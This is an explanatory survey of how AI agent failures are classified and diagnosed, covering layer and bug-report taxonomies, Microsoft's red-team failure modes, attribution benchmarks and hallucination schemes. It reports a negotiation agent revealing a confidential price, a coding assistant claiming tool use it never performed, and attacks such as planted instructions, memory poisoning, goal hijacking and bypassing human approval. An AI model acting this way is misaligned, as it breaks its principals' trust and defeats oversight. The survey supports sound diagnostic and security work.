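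Withholding information is the clearest case of a behavior that counts as a failure in some settings but not others. An agent that keeps a relevant fact from its own team is failing, though in a negotiation it may be doing its job. During talks over a commercial lease, the seller's agent confirmed the agreed terms and also revealed its principal's private minimum price of $350,000, which it had been expressly instructed not to disclose. The two sides had filed matching contracts and the run passed every check on its outcome, so a researcher who collected only failed runs would have missed this trace.

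## Building a taxonomy from system layers, bug reports and attack tests

Traces exist only once an agent has run and someone has saved the record, so a team still designing its agent has none. Even a large collection shows only messages and tool calls, so an overheating processor would not appear in it. Other taxonomies therefore start from the architecture of AI systems, the problems developers report, or deliberate attacks.

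### Eleven layers, from hardware to agents

Lin and Zhang start from the architecture of an AI system, which their failure stack divides into 11 layers. They describe each layer's function, list its typical failures and give examples from transport, energy, healthcare, manufacturing and buildings. In one example, faulty memory in a hospital's graphics processor silently distorts the analysis of scans. In another, a building's monitoring logs stop after a software update and nobody sees the faults that follow. The examples illustrate what could happen and have no dates or places.

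Lin and Zhang also score how prominent each layer is in three kinds of AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. One kind, which they call conventional AI, covers systems that classify, predict or optimise, such as one that forecasts when a train part will need maintenance.

| Layer | Typical failures | Conventional | Generative | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware | Overheating, flipped memory bits | 3 | 3 | 3 |
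| 2. Power and energy | Unstable voltage, empty batteries | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. System software | Driver conflicts, operating-system crashes | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. AI frameworks | Conflicting library versions, unstable training | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. Models | Hallucination, errors on slightly altered inputs | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 6. Data | Noise, wrong labels, changing inputs | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 7. Applications | Interface outages, poor fit with older systems | 4 | 4 | 5 |
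| 8. Execution | Delays, overload | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 9. Monitoring | Missed changes, too many false alarms | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 10. Learning | Retraining on biased data, harmful feedback loops | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 11. AI agent | Wrong goals, conflicts between agents | 1 | 2 | 5 |

These scores reflect Lin and Zhang's judgement of how much reliability work and discussion have concentrated on each layer. They are not risk ratings and are not based on failure counts, so a low score can mean that a layer rarely fails or that people have neglected it. Monitoring, for example, scores only 2 for conventional AI, although Lin and Zhang warn that faults in such less-discussed layers can have serious effects elsewhere. Copying the scores into the occurrence column of a worksheet would therefore confuse attention with how often failures occur.

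They are not much help in setting priorities either, because seven of the 11 layers have the top score for agentic AI. The list of layers is more useful, since a team can use it to think of questions it might otherwise overlook. At layer 8, the online shop's team might ask what happens when the payment service responds slowly. If the orchestrator times out and resends the request, the customer could receive two refunds even though the model made no mistake. At layer 10, the team might realise that training a new model on past refunds would mean training it on the incorrect ones too.

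Some of the layers overlap. Data drift belongs to layer 6, model drift to layer 5, concept drift to layer 10 and undetected drift to layer 9. If customers start ordering a new kind of product and the agent's refunds slowly get worse, an analyst could put the failure under any of these four layers, and the stack has no rule for choosing between them. The stack works as a checklist for a design review, but two teams that used it to count failures would probably get different totals for each layer.

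### Faults that developers reported and repaired

Shah and colleagues built their taxonomy from problems that developers had already fixed. They searched GitHub for AI agent projects that were active in June 2025 and had more than 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and at least 30 issues (reports of problems or requests). They screened the 47 Python projects by hand and kept 40. The annotators' agreement on what counted as agent software was low in the first round, with a kappa of 0.32, but rose to 0.83 after they refined the criteria.

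They collected closed issues and merged pull requests, which are code changes that the maintainers have accepted, from these projects. The issue describes what went wrong and the pull request shows how the developers fixed it, whereas a trace contains the agent's behaviour but not the defect in the code. Keyword searches and other filters left 19,947 items. Two of the authors checked 68 of them and found that about a third were not faults, so the team used GPT-4.1 to remove more of the non-faults, which left 13,602 items. In a test on 68 labelled items, the model recognised 97% of the real faults, but its overall accuracy was 83%, so most of its mistakes were items it should have removed.

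The team then drew a random sample of 385 items, the usual size for estimating a percentage to within five points at 95% confidence. The sample preserved the mix of project types, with 234 items from frameworks, which developers use to build agents, and only 37 from finished applications. The taxonomy therefore describes the problems people have with frameworks much better than those customers have with finished applications.

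Two of the authors coded the items in batches of 25 and met after each batch to settle unclear cases. As in the trace studies, they began with short descriptions and merged them into categories, but they arranged the categories by the part of the system that was at fault. The result has 34 fault types in 14 categories, which fall under four headings:

| Part of the system | Faults | Examples |
|---|---|---|
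| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | A library no longer installs; an error message disappears |
| Agent reasoning and control | 86 | The program calls the model incorrectly; the agent does not stop |
| Context and memory | 67 | The program misinterprets a file or a model's output |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | A tool call has the wrong arguments; a password is missing |

These add up to 370 rather than 385. The paper also counts only 352 symptoms and 361 root causes, and does not explain the gaps. It reports a kappa for selecting and classifying the projects, but not for the fault labels.

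The most common symptom was a data or validation error (22.7%), in which one component cannot interpret what another passes to it. In one project, a function returned nothing where the next component expected a pair of values, and the program crashed. Runtime errors that interrupted the agent's work came next (19.3%), followed by exceptions that the program didn't handle (12.8%). Odd behaviour by the agent, such as repeating steps or breaking its assigned role, made up only 6.8%.

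Data schema mismatches, in which two components make different assumptions about the format or meaning of the same data, were the largest group of root causes (28.0%). Dependency drift, in which an outside library changes and the agent's software no longer works with it, accounted for 21.9%. Difficulty keeping track of the agent's state, meaning its past actions and the information it has so far, accounted for 14.1%, and changes in the interfaces through which programs call models accounted for 11.6%.

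### From the symptom back to the cause

A developer usually sees the symptom first, so it would help to know which cause tends to lie behind it. To find such links, Shah and colleagues used Apriori, an algorithm that searches a dataset for labels that often occur together. It expresses each link as a rule with a confidence:

confidence (X → Y) = cases with both X and Y / cases with X

The five strongest rules from symptom to cause were these:

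| Symptom | Root cause | Cases | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency installation error | Dependency drift | 26 of 28 | 93% |
| Build error | Dependency drift | 18 of 32 | 56% |
| Agent behaviour anomaly | State management complexity | 12 of 24 | 50% |
| Error in the interaction with the model | Model interface instability | 10 of 22 | 45% |
| Unhandled exception | Error propagation failure | 19 of 45 | 42% |

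The strongest rule is the least surprising, since a changed library is the obvious thing to check when a library won't install. The rule about behaviour anomalies is more useful. It gives a developer whose agent repeats itself a reason to check how the program stores the agent's progress before checking the model, although the cause is elsewhere in half of the cases.

Other rules run from fault to symptom and are easy to misread as running the other way. Of the faults in handling structured data, 61% showed up as data or validation errors, but by the published counts only 28 of 80 such errors (35%) came from these faults. Shah and colleagues reverse a rule themselves when they advise developers who see an interface error to check the rendering first, because 77% of rendering defects appear as interface errors. The advice happens to be sound, since 10 of the 15 interface errors did come from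 rendering defects. Shah and colleagues rightly present all the rules as patterns of co-occurrence rather than proof of causation.

To check the taxonomy against experience, the researchers asked 145 practitioners to rate the relevance of each fault type from 1 to 5. The mean was 3.97, three quarters of the ratings were 4 or 5, and 83.8% of the respondents thought the taxonomy broadly reflected what they had seen. This makes it unlikely that the categories are artefacts of the coding. But it is easy to call a plausible fault relevant, and the mean ratings for the four parts of the system differ little. Infrastructure had by far the most faults but the lowest mean (3.93), while tools and outside services had the fewest faults and the highest mean (4.04), so the survey can't be used to estimate how often faults occur. Some respondents were also leading contributors to the projects the faults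 came from.

Their written comments were more critical. One respondent said that many failures involve output that looks correct but is logically wrong, and wanted the taxonomy to separate these from formatting errors. Others said the taxonomy left out breakdowns in coordination between agents, workflows that stall while waiting for human approval, and agents that keep calling a service after they have finished the task.

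### What never becomes a bug report

These complaints are to be expected, because a failure enters a bug tracker only if someone notices it and blames the software. A customer who receives 40 euros too much may do neither. Shah and colleagues then filtered out reports that nobody could reproduce, treating them as noise. This is normal practice for ordinary software, but an agent can fail on a request and succeed on the next attempt because the model gives a different answer, so the rule excludes some of the failures peculiar to agents. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) similarly keeps only bugs with a confirmed fix in the core of a framework. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also draws on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, which adds problems without a fix, but only those that a developer found puzzling enough to ask about.

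In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that occur only when the model gives a particular response and the surrounding program handles it badly. They began with 32,373 issues from two coding assistants, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI. Filtering left 3,037 bug reports with enough discussion to analyse, and only 255 of these (8.4%) were of this kind.

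Silent errors, in which the agent produced a fluent but wrong result without any warning, were the largest group, with 108 of the 255 cases, even though the collection depends on people noticing them. In one case, a coding assistant said it had started a program, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the log contained no such calls.

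The kinds of failure also vary with the type of software. Silent errors made up 56 of the 82 cases in Codex but only 5 of the 47 in LangChain, where 37 were crashes. Most of the faults in Shah and colleagues' sample came from frameworks, which may partly explain why so few involved odd behaviour by the agent. The 8.4% is not a reliable estimate of the model's share of all agent failures, because users who get a bad answer often try again instead of filing a report.

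### Attacks on deployed agents

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses before others do, published its own taxonomy in April 2025. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, draws on interviews with outside developers, discussions with teams across the company, and reviews of existing systems that included code, threat models and some active tests. A threat model is a structured account of who might attack a system, where and how. The team also looked at designs that researchers were still working on, since the taxonomy was meant to anticipate future failures. Microsoft's accounts differ a little on how much of the taxonomy came from testing. Its 2025 announcement lists failures found in attacks on its own agents first among the inputs, whereas a later account calls this version largely forward-looking and puts interviews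 and threat modelling first.

The taxonomy sorts 27 failure modes in two ways. First, it separates 16 security failures, which compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from 11 safety failures, which harm users or society and need no attacker. In one safety failure, a user discussing a database record tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. Second, it separates 10 novel modes, which occur only in agentic systems, from 17 existing ones that become more serious there. Impersonation, in which a malicious agent takes the name of a legitimate one and receives the work meant for it, is novel, while hallucination is an existing mode. Bryan and colleagues call their work a failure mode and effects analysis. They link failures to effects such as incorrect decisions or loss of trust, but they describe the impact in words instead of rating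 it.

Version 2.0 followed in June 2026, after a year of attacks on deployed systems. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* lists seven additions:

| Added mode | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A plugin, tool or prompt template from outside contains harmful instructions |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to another goal |
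| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a role or permission it doesn't have, and nobody checks |
| Visual attack | Something on the screen contains instructions for an agent that operates a computer |
| Session context contamination | Material planted early in a long session biases later steps |
| Protocol and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the standards that connect agents to tools |
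| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or internal structure |

The tests confirmed that three failure modes from the first version were important. The one testers exploited most consistently was bypassing human approval. Their most reliable way into a system was planting instructions in outside content, such as a document the agent reads. They often combined this with memory poisoning, in which the planted instructions enter the agent's long-term memory and affect later sessions.

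Two of the additions, session context contamination and capability disclosure, also stood out in the tests. Session context contamination worked well and was hard to detect because no single step looked abnormal. Detecting it would require a monitor that examines the whole session, which most of the systems lacked. Capability disclosure did less harm by itself, but many of the most damaging attacks depended on details the agent had revealed, often simply because the testers asked.

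The additions reflect new technology as well as test results. In 2025, security researchers published 99 vulnerabilities in software for the Model Context Protocol, by then the standard way of connecting models to tools. Agents that operate a computer through its screen also moved from research into production that year. Some of the new categories overlap. For example, a third-party tool with a poisoned description could count as supply chain compromise or as plugin abuse.

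The account is of little use for estimating frequency, because Microsoft reports "high" and "very high" frequencies without giving the number of systems, attempts or successes. Even with those numbers, the results would show what skilled attackers can achieve when they choose the target, which might be very different from what happens in ordinary use. The post also mentions that the tests disproved some of the original predictions but doesn't identify them, although teams that built defences around the first version would want to know which ones. All seven additions concern attacks, so the update offers little to teams whose agents make mistakes without being attacked.

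### One double refund under five schemes

Suppose the refund agent has correctly paid back 80 euros for the broken headphones. Two days later the customer asks where her money is. The agent looks up the order and finds the refund status "pending", which in this database means the bank has accepted the payment and is processing it. The agent concludes that nobody has sent the money yet. It pays another 80 euros and apologises for the delay, and no tool reports an error.

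None of the five schemes was designed around this case, so the choice of labels is partly a matter of judgement.

| Scheme | Label | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Step repetition; no or incomplete verification | Check for an earlier refund before paying |
| AgentRx | Misinterpretation of tool output | Make the tool's output clearer, or improve how the model reads it |
| Layer stack | Data, models or monitoring | Define the status field, change the model, or raise an alarm at a second refund |
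| Software fault taxonomy | Input interpretation fault; agent behaviour anomaly; data schema mismatch | Agree on what each status means and enforce it in the code |
| Microsoft's taxonomy | Safety failure, closest to hallucination; effect: incorrect decision | Put fixed limits on payments, or require approval |

MAST and AgentRx place the problem at different steps of the same trace. Under MAST, the visible failures are the second payment, which repeats finished work, and the missing check before it. AgentRx requires a single critical failure, which is the agent's earlier misreading of "pending". A developer with only the MAST labels might add a check but leave the confusing word in place, so the agent would keep telling customers that their refunds had not been sent. With only the AgentRx label, the developer might reword the status without adding a check to prevent another double payment.

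The layer stack is most useful for deciding who should act. The database team owns the field, the supplier owns the model and the operations team owns the alarms. Lin and Zhang warn that operators may blame the application when the fault is in the data or the model, and this could easily happen here.

Only the software fault taxonomy has a label for the ambiguous status as a cause. However, its association rules would wrongly point the developer to state management, which Shah and colleagues found to be the most common cause of odd agent behaviour. The record was correct and up to date, although a repeated payment does look like the result of a program losing track of what it has done. If the shop had also explained the status clearly in the tool's description, the software would have had no defect, and the failure would have been the kind of plausible but wrong reasoning that the survey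 respondent found missing.

Microsoft's taxonomy fits this case worst. Bryan and colleagues use "misinterpretation of instructions" for misunderstanding what the user wants, but the agent understood that the customer wanted her money. Hallucination is closer because the agent treated a false statement as fact, though it had misread a record rather than made something up. The taxonomy would be much more useful if the customer had worded her message to trick the agent into paying again. That would be a security failure, and rewording the status field would not help.

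The shop should probably start with the check before payment, which compares the total already refunded for an item with its price. This would also stop a double refund caused by a slow payment service rather than a misreading. The check has to work item by item, because a limit of one refund per order would block a legitimate claim if the carrying case broke next week. Renaming "pending" to "sent to bank" takes little work and is also worth doing.

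The double refund would count as step repetition in a study that used MAST and as misread tool output in one that used AgentRx. Two studies could therefore rank failures quite differently even if they examined the same runs, so their published statistics may not be directly comparable.

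## Finding the step and cause that made a run fail

Failure attribution means finding the step, the agent and the cause responsible for a failed run. AgentRx's annotators did this by hand, which would be too slow for an online shop with hundreds of failed refunds. Most automatic methods use a language model to read the trace and identify the step.

### Three steps that could take the blame

Suppose the refund agent handles the complaint about the headphones in 12 steps. At step 2 it leaves a digit out of the order number, the lookup tool rejects the call, and the agent tries again with the right number. At step 4 it mistakes the 120 euros for the price of the headphones. It pays the customer at step 7. At step 11 the bookkeeping tool returns an error because the refund is larger than the item's price.

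The first error is at step 2, the critical failure at step 4 and the last visible symptom at step 11. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the consequences of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later. A developer who started from the error message would examine the bookkeeping tool, and one who repaired the first error would improve how the agent copies order numbers, but neither repair would have saved the 40 euros.

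### Who&When: naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on failure attribution. The model reads the log of a failed run and names the responsible agent and the decisive step. The dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems built on GPT-4o. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm had assembled the team for a single question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a general-purpose team designed by hand, and have up to 130 steps.

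The definition of a decisive step is counterfactual. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let *τ*′ be the same run with the mistake at step *t* corrected. Step *t* is decisive if

*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0

If correcting any one of several steps would have changed the outcome, the earliest counts as the step that made the run fail. The labels come from three experts who read the logs and judged which correction would have changed the outcome, not from an experiment. They spent 84 hours on the work and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, which they settled by discussion.

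The definition also allows the steps after the correction to change so that they are correct too. Taken literally, this favours early mistakes, because a run in which everything after step *t* goes right will usually succeed. AgentRx instead picks the point where the actual agents stopped recovering, which can give a very different answer. In the run with the PDF file described earlier, the Who&When label is step 3, where the browsing agent could not access the document, whereas Barke and colleagues chose step 33. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) criticise the dataset on similar grounds, arguing that as agents get better at repairing their own mistakes, the first mistake is less likely to be the one that matters.

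Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to diagnose failed runs. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. Reading the whole log worked best for identifying the agent responsible, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step worked best for identifying the step, but its average accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 11.6% for choosing a step at random. On the longest logs, step accuracy fell to nearly zero with all three methods.

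These figures are from 2025, and later methods do much better on the short runs. Bi and colleagues built AgentScope, which converts a trace into a graph, checks it for ten kinds of failure and selects the decisive one. Depending on the set-up, it found the labelled step in 25.4% to 77.8% of the algorithm-generated runs and in 22.4% to 34.5% of the Magentic-One runs, or at most 20 of 58.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the step that made the run fail in 45.4% of the algorithm-generated runs and 33.3% of the Magentic-One runs, without asking a model for a written diagnosis. It passes the trace through an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and records the model's internal activations at each step. A small trained network then scores the steps, partly by how far their activations depart from the average in successful runs. In the same comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, went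 through the logs step by step and found the step in 32.0% and 19.0% of the runs, respectively. Newer models have therefore helped, but long runs remain difficult even for specialised methods.

### How AgentRx collects evidence

AgentRx gives the judge a list of suspicious steps along with the log. An adapter first converts the log into a common format with numbered steps, so the same software can process logs from different agent systems.

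A language model then writes constraints, which are rules a correct run should satisfy. It derives global constraints once, from the tools' schemas (the specifications of their inputs and outputs) and any company policy. In the standard version, it also adds dynamic constraints at each step, based on the task and the run so far. For the refund agent, a global constraint might require a manager's approval for large refunds. After the order lookup, a dynamic constraint might cap the refund at the 80 euros listed for the headphones.

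Each constraint has two parts. The guard specifies when the constraint applies, and the assertion specifies what must then be true. At step *k*, AgentRx evaluates constraint *C* as follows:

| Guard of *C* at step *k* | Assertion of *C* at step *k* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not met | Not tested | Skip |
| Met | True | Satisfied |
| Met | False | Violated: record the step, the constraint and the evidence |

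The guard for the refund limit would be a call to the payment tool. AgentRx would check the constraint only at those calls and record a violation when the agent tries to pay 120 euros.

A short program can check simple assertions such as this one. Others require a language model, for example the rule that a customer must have agreed before the agent cancels an order. For that check, the model is instructed to disregard any criterion it can't clearly decide, so an ambiguous conversation passes.

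Finally, an LLM judge receives the task, the trace, the list of violations and usually the checklist of questions for AgentRx's nine failure categories. It picks the first step with enough evidence to explain the failure, assigns a category and gives a short reason. It may ignore a violation that looks like a false alarm given the rest of the trace.

### The T-shirt count

In one of the retail runs, for example, the agent gave a customer information about T-shirts at step 3, even though the policy required it to verify her identity first. At step 7, after looking up the product, it wrongly told her that 11 T-shirt options were available.

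AgentRx generated a constraint for this situation. Its guard is met when the assistant mentions T-shirts at step 7. The assertion is a small program that extracts the number from the assistant's message, finds the most recent product lookup and counts the variants marked as available. If the lookup contains, say, ten such variants, the program compares 11 with 10 and returns "false". The logged violation includes the claim and the tool output that contradicts it, and it points to "misinterpretation of tool output", the category the annotators gave this run.

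The same program can also raise false alarms. It looks for a number directly before the word "available" and, if there is none, takes the first number in the message. If the agent had written "We have 3 colours and 10 T-shirts", the program would have extracted the 3 and reported a mistake the agent had not made.

### What the 75% gain means

Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx is more accurate at locating the critical step than the Who&When method, with an average relative gain of 75%. They adapted Who&When to their data and to their definition of a critical failure. On the retail runs, for example, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 42.7% with AgentRx, but most of its diagnoses were still wrong about the step.

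The absolute figures are below. "Judge alone" means GPT-5 with the trace and the category definitions, but without constraints or the checklist.

| Setting | Median steps per run | Correct step, judge alone | Correct step, AgentRx | Correct category, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail helpdesk | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 47.0% |
| Faults in cloud services | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 65.9% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% | 46.2% |
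| Earlier research datasets | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 59.3% |

AgentRx scores 2 to 13 percentage points higher than the judge alone. Much of its advantage over the Who&When method therefore seems to come from the judge and its instructions. The high score for cloud services is also less impressive than it looks, because a typical run there has only three steps to choose from.

The AgentRx columns show the best of several versions for each setting, which probably overstates the method's performance somewhat. For cloud services, the version that was best at finding the step gave the judge the checklist but no violations. The constraints helped most on the retail runs, where a written policy was available. They did not improve results on the Magentic-One runs when OpenAI's o3 was the judge.

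Some failures violate no constraint. In 13 of the 39 retail runs, the annotators attributed the failure to missing information, as when a customer asked for a black lamp and the shop had several. The judge recognised none of these cases, even when given both the checklist and the violations, probably because the constraints check what the agent says and does, not whether it failed to ask a necessary question.

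A real violation can also point to the wrong step. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator based its plan on the false assumption that a PDF had been downloaded. AgentRx treated the last visible symptom, a safety filter that blocked the agents at step 51, as the cause, and classified the failure as "guardrails triggered" instead of "invention of new information".

At the prices Barke and colleagues used, diagnosing a failed run costs only 5 cents with the judge alone and 18 cents with a simpler version of AgentRx that writes all its constraints at once.

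### How far to trust automatic labels

Researchers now use language models to label training data for other diagnostic systems. Jin and colleagues asked three models from different companies (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6) to identify the responsible step in 1,496 failed runs.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 766 | 51% |
| Two of three agree | 346 | 23% |
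| Sent to manual review | 384 | 26% |

The three strong models often choose the same step in runs that average 26 steps, which is reassuring, but they may share a tendency to blame the first step that looks odd. People reviewed only the remaining 384 runs, so any mistake the models shared went into the training data. "Unanimous" also covers only the valid answers, so it doesn't always mean that three models agreed.

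Models do better when they only have to identify which kinds of error are present. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed debates, in which several models discuss a question over multiple rounds. Three people labelled each of 200 sampled traces, and the researchers compared their final labels with those from an automatic pipeline. The F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the pipeline assigns wrong labels or misses correct ones, was 0.91 on six broad categories and 0.84 on the finer ones.

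The annotators also found the finer categories harder, with agreement of 0.82 on the broad categories and 0.73 on the finer ones. These scores use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two people share by the number of different labels they used between them. A Jaccard score *J* converts to an F1 of 2*J* / (1 + *J*), or roughly 0.90 and 0.84 here, although the conversion is only approximate for averages. The pipeline therefore matched the settled labels about as closely as the annotators matched one another.

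However, a correct list of errors does not identify the cause. Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Sticking to a wrong interpretation of the question was a much better indicator of failure, occurring in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones.

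A failure may also have more than one defensible diagnosis. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore accepts several failure-inducing steps per run and uses an LLM judge to grade the explanations. Three judges ranked the diagnosing models in much the same order, but all three could still have been too generous to the same kind of plausible explanation.

The log itself can also be a limitation, since some logs record only what each agent wrote and omit what it was given to read. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% from using full traces, a result from the dataset introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. The shop could easily benefit from this by saving the complete input to every model call.

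Totals across runs can be more reliable than individual diagnoses. In the Magentic-One runs, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failure, although they did poorly on single runs. But this works only if the mistakes roughly cancel out. On the retail runs, AgentRx's totals would have omitted the most common cause of failure, missing information.

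### Correct the step and run it again

A label that identifies a step as the cause of a failure is a claim about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at that step. Researchers can test the claim by restoring the situation before the step, correcting the action and letting the agent continue.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests diagnoses by rerunning failed runs from a changed step. The runs take place in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. The tools always return the same result in the same state, so a program can restore the exact situation before any step. A diagnosing model reads the failed run and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues from there five separate times, and the program checks the final state, including whether each refund is correct to the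 cent.

Some of these attempts might succeed by luck. Canale and Soulis therefore also run a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action and continues five times:

causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

If the refund agent succeeds in four of five attempts after the correction and in one of five after the placebo, the causal repair is 80% − 20%, or 60 percentage points. Without the placebo, an evaluator would attribute all 80 points to the diagnosis.

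The researchers tested 13 models on 62 failures, choosing runs that usually failed again when restarted. The placebo succeeded in 3.5% of attempts on average. The best model, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points on causal repair, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model. The ranking means little, since no difference between two models remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting.

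Canale and Soulis cite work by Naagarajan and Streif showing that always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets, so a model could score well without understanding the run. This shortcut works less well under replay. When the study forced a strong model to intervene at the last step, the model's causal repair fell by 17.1 points.

A successful repair shows that the run could still be saved at that step, but that step may not be the original cause. If the refund agent misreads the price at step 4, changing the payment at step 7 from 120 to 80 euros would also produce the right outcome, but the misreading would remain. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this limitation. Repair can also miss a real cause when a run contains two independent errors, because correcting either one alone changes nothing. They mention Causal Agent Replay, which divides responsibility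 among interacting steps, but its validation so far is on synthetic models.

Other researchers start with a successful run, add an error, and observe whether the run then fails. Bi and colleagues built the AgentErrata dataset this way. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) changes the evidence that a search agent has retrieved, for instance by inserting an outdated fact, and lets the agent continue. Who&When Pro, a 12,326-run successor to Who&When, keeps only the inserted errors that turn success into failure, so its labels are based on an observed change in outcome instead of an expert's opinion.

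These inserted errors seem to be much easier to find. After training on part of Who&When Pro, ReCast found the right step in 91.4% of the text-based test runs, compared with 33.3% of the natural Magentic-One failures in the original dataset. Much of the difference is probably because the test runs resemble the training runs and the text-based runs average only about six steps. An inserted mistake may also stand out from the surrounding text. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro because results on them are close to the maximum. A high score on such data is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on the shop's own failures.

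The shop could use replay only in a test copy of its systems, since it can't unsend an email or easily take back a payment. It would also need to simulate the customer. It could sensibly have a diagnostic model propose several steps, then test each one by replay. ReCast's results support this approach. On one set of runs from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, its first choice was correct in 35.7% of runs, but its top five included the right step in 78.0%.

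## Failures in generated content

When an agent's run fails, an analyst can investigate the steps in its trace, but a language model that only writes an answer may take just one step, so the analyst has to look for the failure in the text. The best-studied failure of this kind is hallucination, in which the model presents as fact something that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. A model can also leave out something important, change its answer when the question changes slightly, or agree with a user who is wrong.

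### What goes wrong in an answer

The simplest failure is a false statement about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. For a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and none mentioned the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

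A model can also make a claim that is unsupported by the source it was supposed to follow. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article about Paris whose summary adds that the city has Europe's largest rainforest. The source may also be audio. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites the case of OpenAI's speech-recognition system Whisper, which inserted invented content into transcripts of medical conversations.

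Omissions are harder to notice because every sentence that remains can be true. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its current flagship model, describes how omissions arise in long programming sessions. When a session's text exceeds what the model can read at once, the software replaces it with a summary, and each summary may lose details such as why an earlier fix failed. The model could then try the same fix again. OpenAI's remedy, still experimental at launch, lets Astra keep notes and search the older text.

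Small changes in a question can also change the answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about things that don't exist. The six main models hallucinated in 33.4% of cases when asked what a made-up concept means, but in 16.2% when asked whether it exists. The two questions differ in more than wording, but a model that denies that something exists shouldn't also define it.

Finally, a model may adopt a user's mistake, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose a customer writes that the shop's policy gives her 60 days to return the headphones, when it gives 30, and the model confirms 60. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) traces this tendency to training on human ratings, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. The reply also contradicts the policy, so an analyst could equally classify it as an unsupported claim.

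### Why the taxonomies disagree

Researchers classify hallucinations in at least three ways, partly because they began with different tasks. A 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues covered tasks such as summarisation, in which the model works from a source. In its terms, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something the source neither supports nor refutes.

This division fits chatbots poorly, since someone who asks for a birthday supplies no source text. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed distinguishing factuality errors from faithfulness errors, according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). A factuality error conflicts with the real world, while a faithfulness error conflicts with the user's instructions, the supplied text or the answer's own logic.

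*HalluLens* (2025) returns to the older terms but changes their meaning. Intrinsic hallucinations are inconsistent with the input, and extrinsic ones are inconsistent with the training data. A statement that was correct when training ended but has since become outdated doesn't count as a hallucination.

To see the difference, suppose the shop tells its model to draft replies using only the returns policy. The policy allows 30 days for returns and lists a shipping fee of 5 euros, which the shop has since raised to 6. Some of the labels below are judgement calls.

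| What the draft contains | Older intrinsic/extrinsic division | Factuality/faithfulness | *HalluLens* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A return period of 14 days | Intrinsic | Faithfulness | Intrinsic |
| A wrong launch year for the headphones, which the policy doesn't mention | Extrinsic | Factuality, and faithfulness because of the instruction | Extrinsic if the training data had the right year |
| The manufacturer's correct home city, which the policy doesn't mention | Extrinsic | Faithfulness | Intrinsic |
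| The outdated fee of 5 euros | None | Factuality | None |

The third draft contains a true statement that is extrinsic in one scheme and intrinsic in another. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) explains part of the confusion by arguing that factuality and faithfulness mix the source of an error with the standard for judging it. The source may be that the model misread its input or lacked the knowledge, while the standard is whether its answer is consistent or correct.

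Asking which check would catch each mistake is more useful to the shop. Comparing the draft with the policy would reveal the wrong return period and both additions. The shop would need an outside reference to find that the launch year is wrong and the city is right, and an updated policy to correct the fee.

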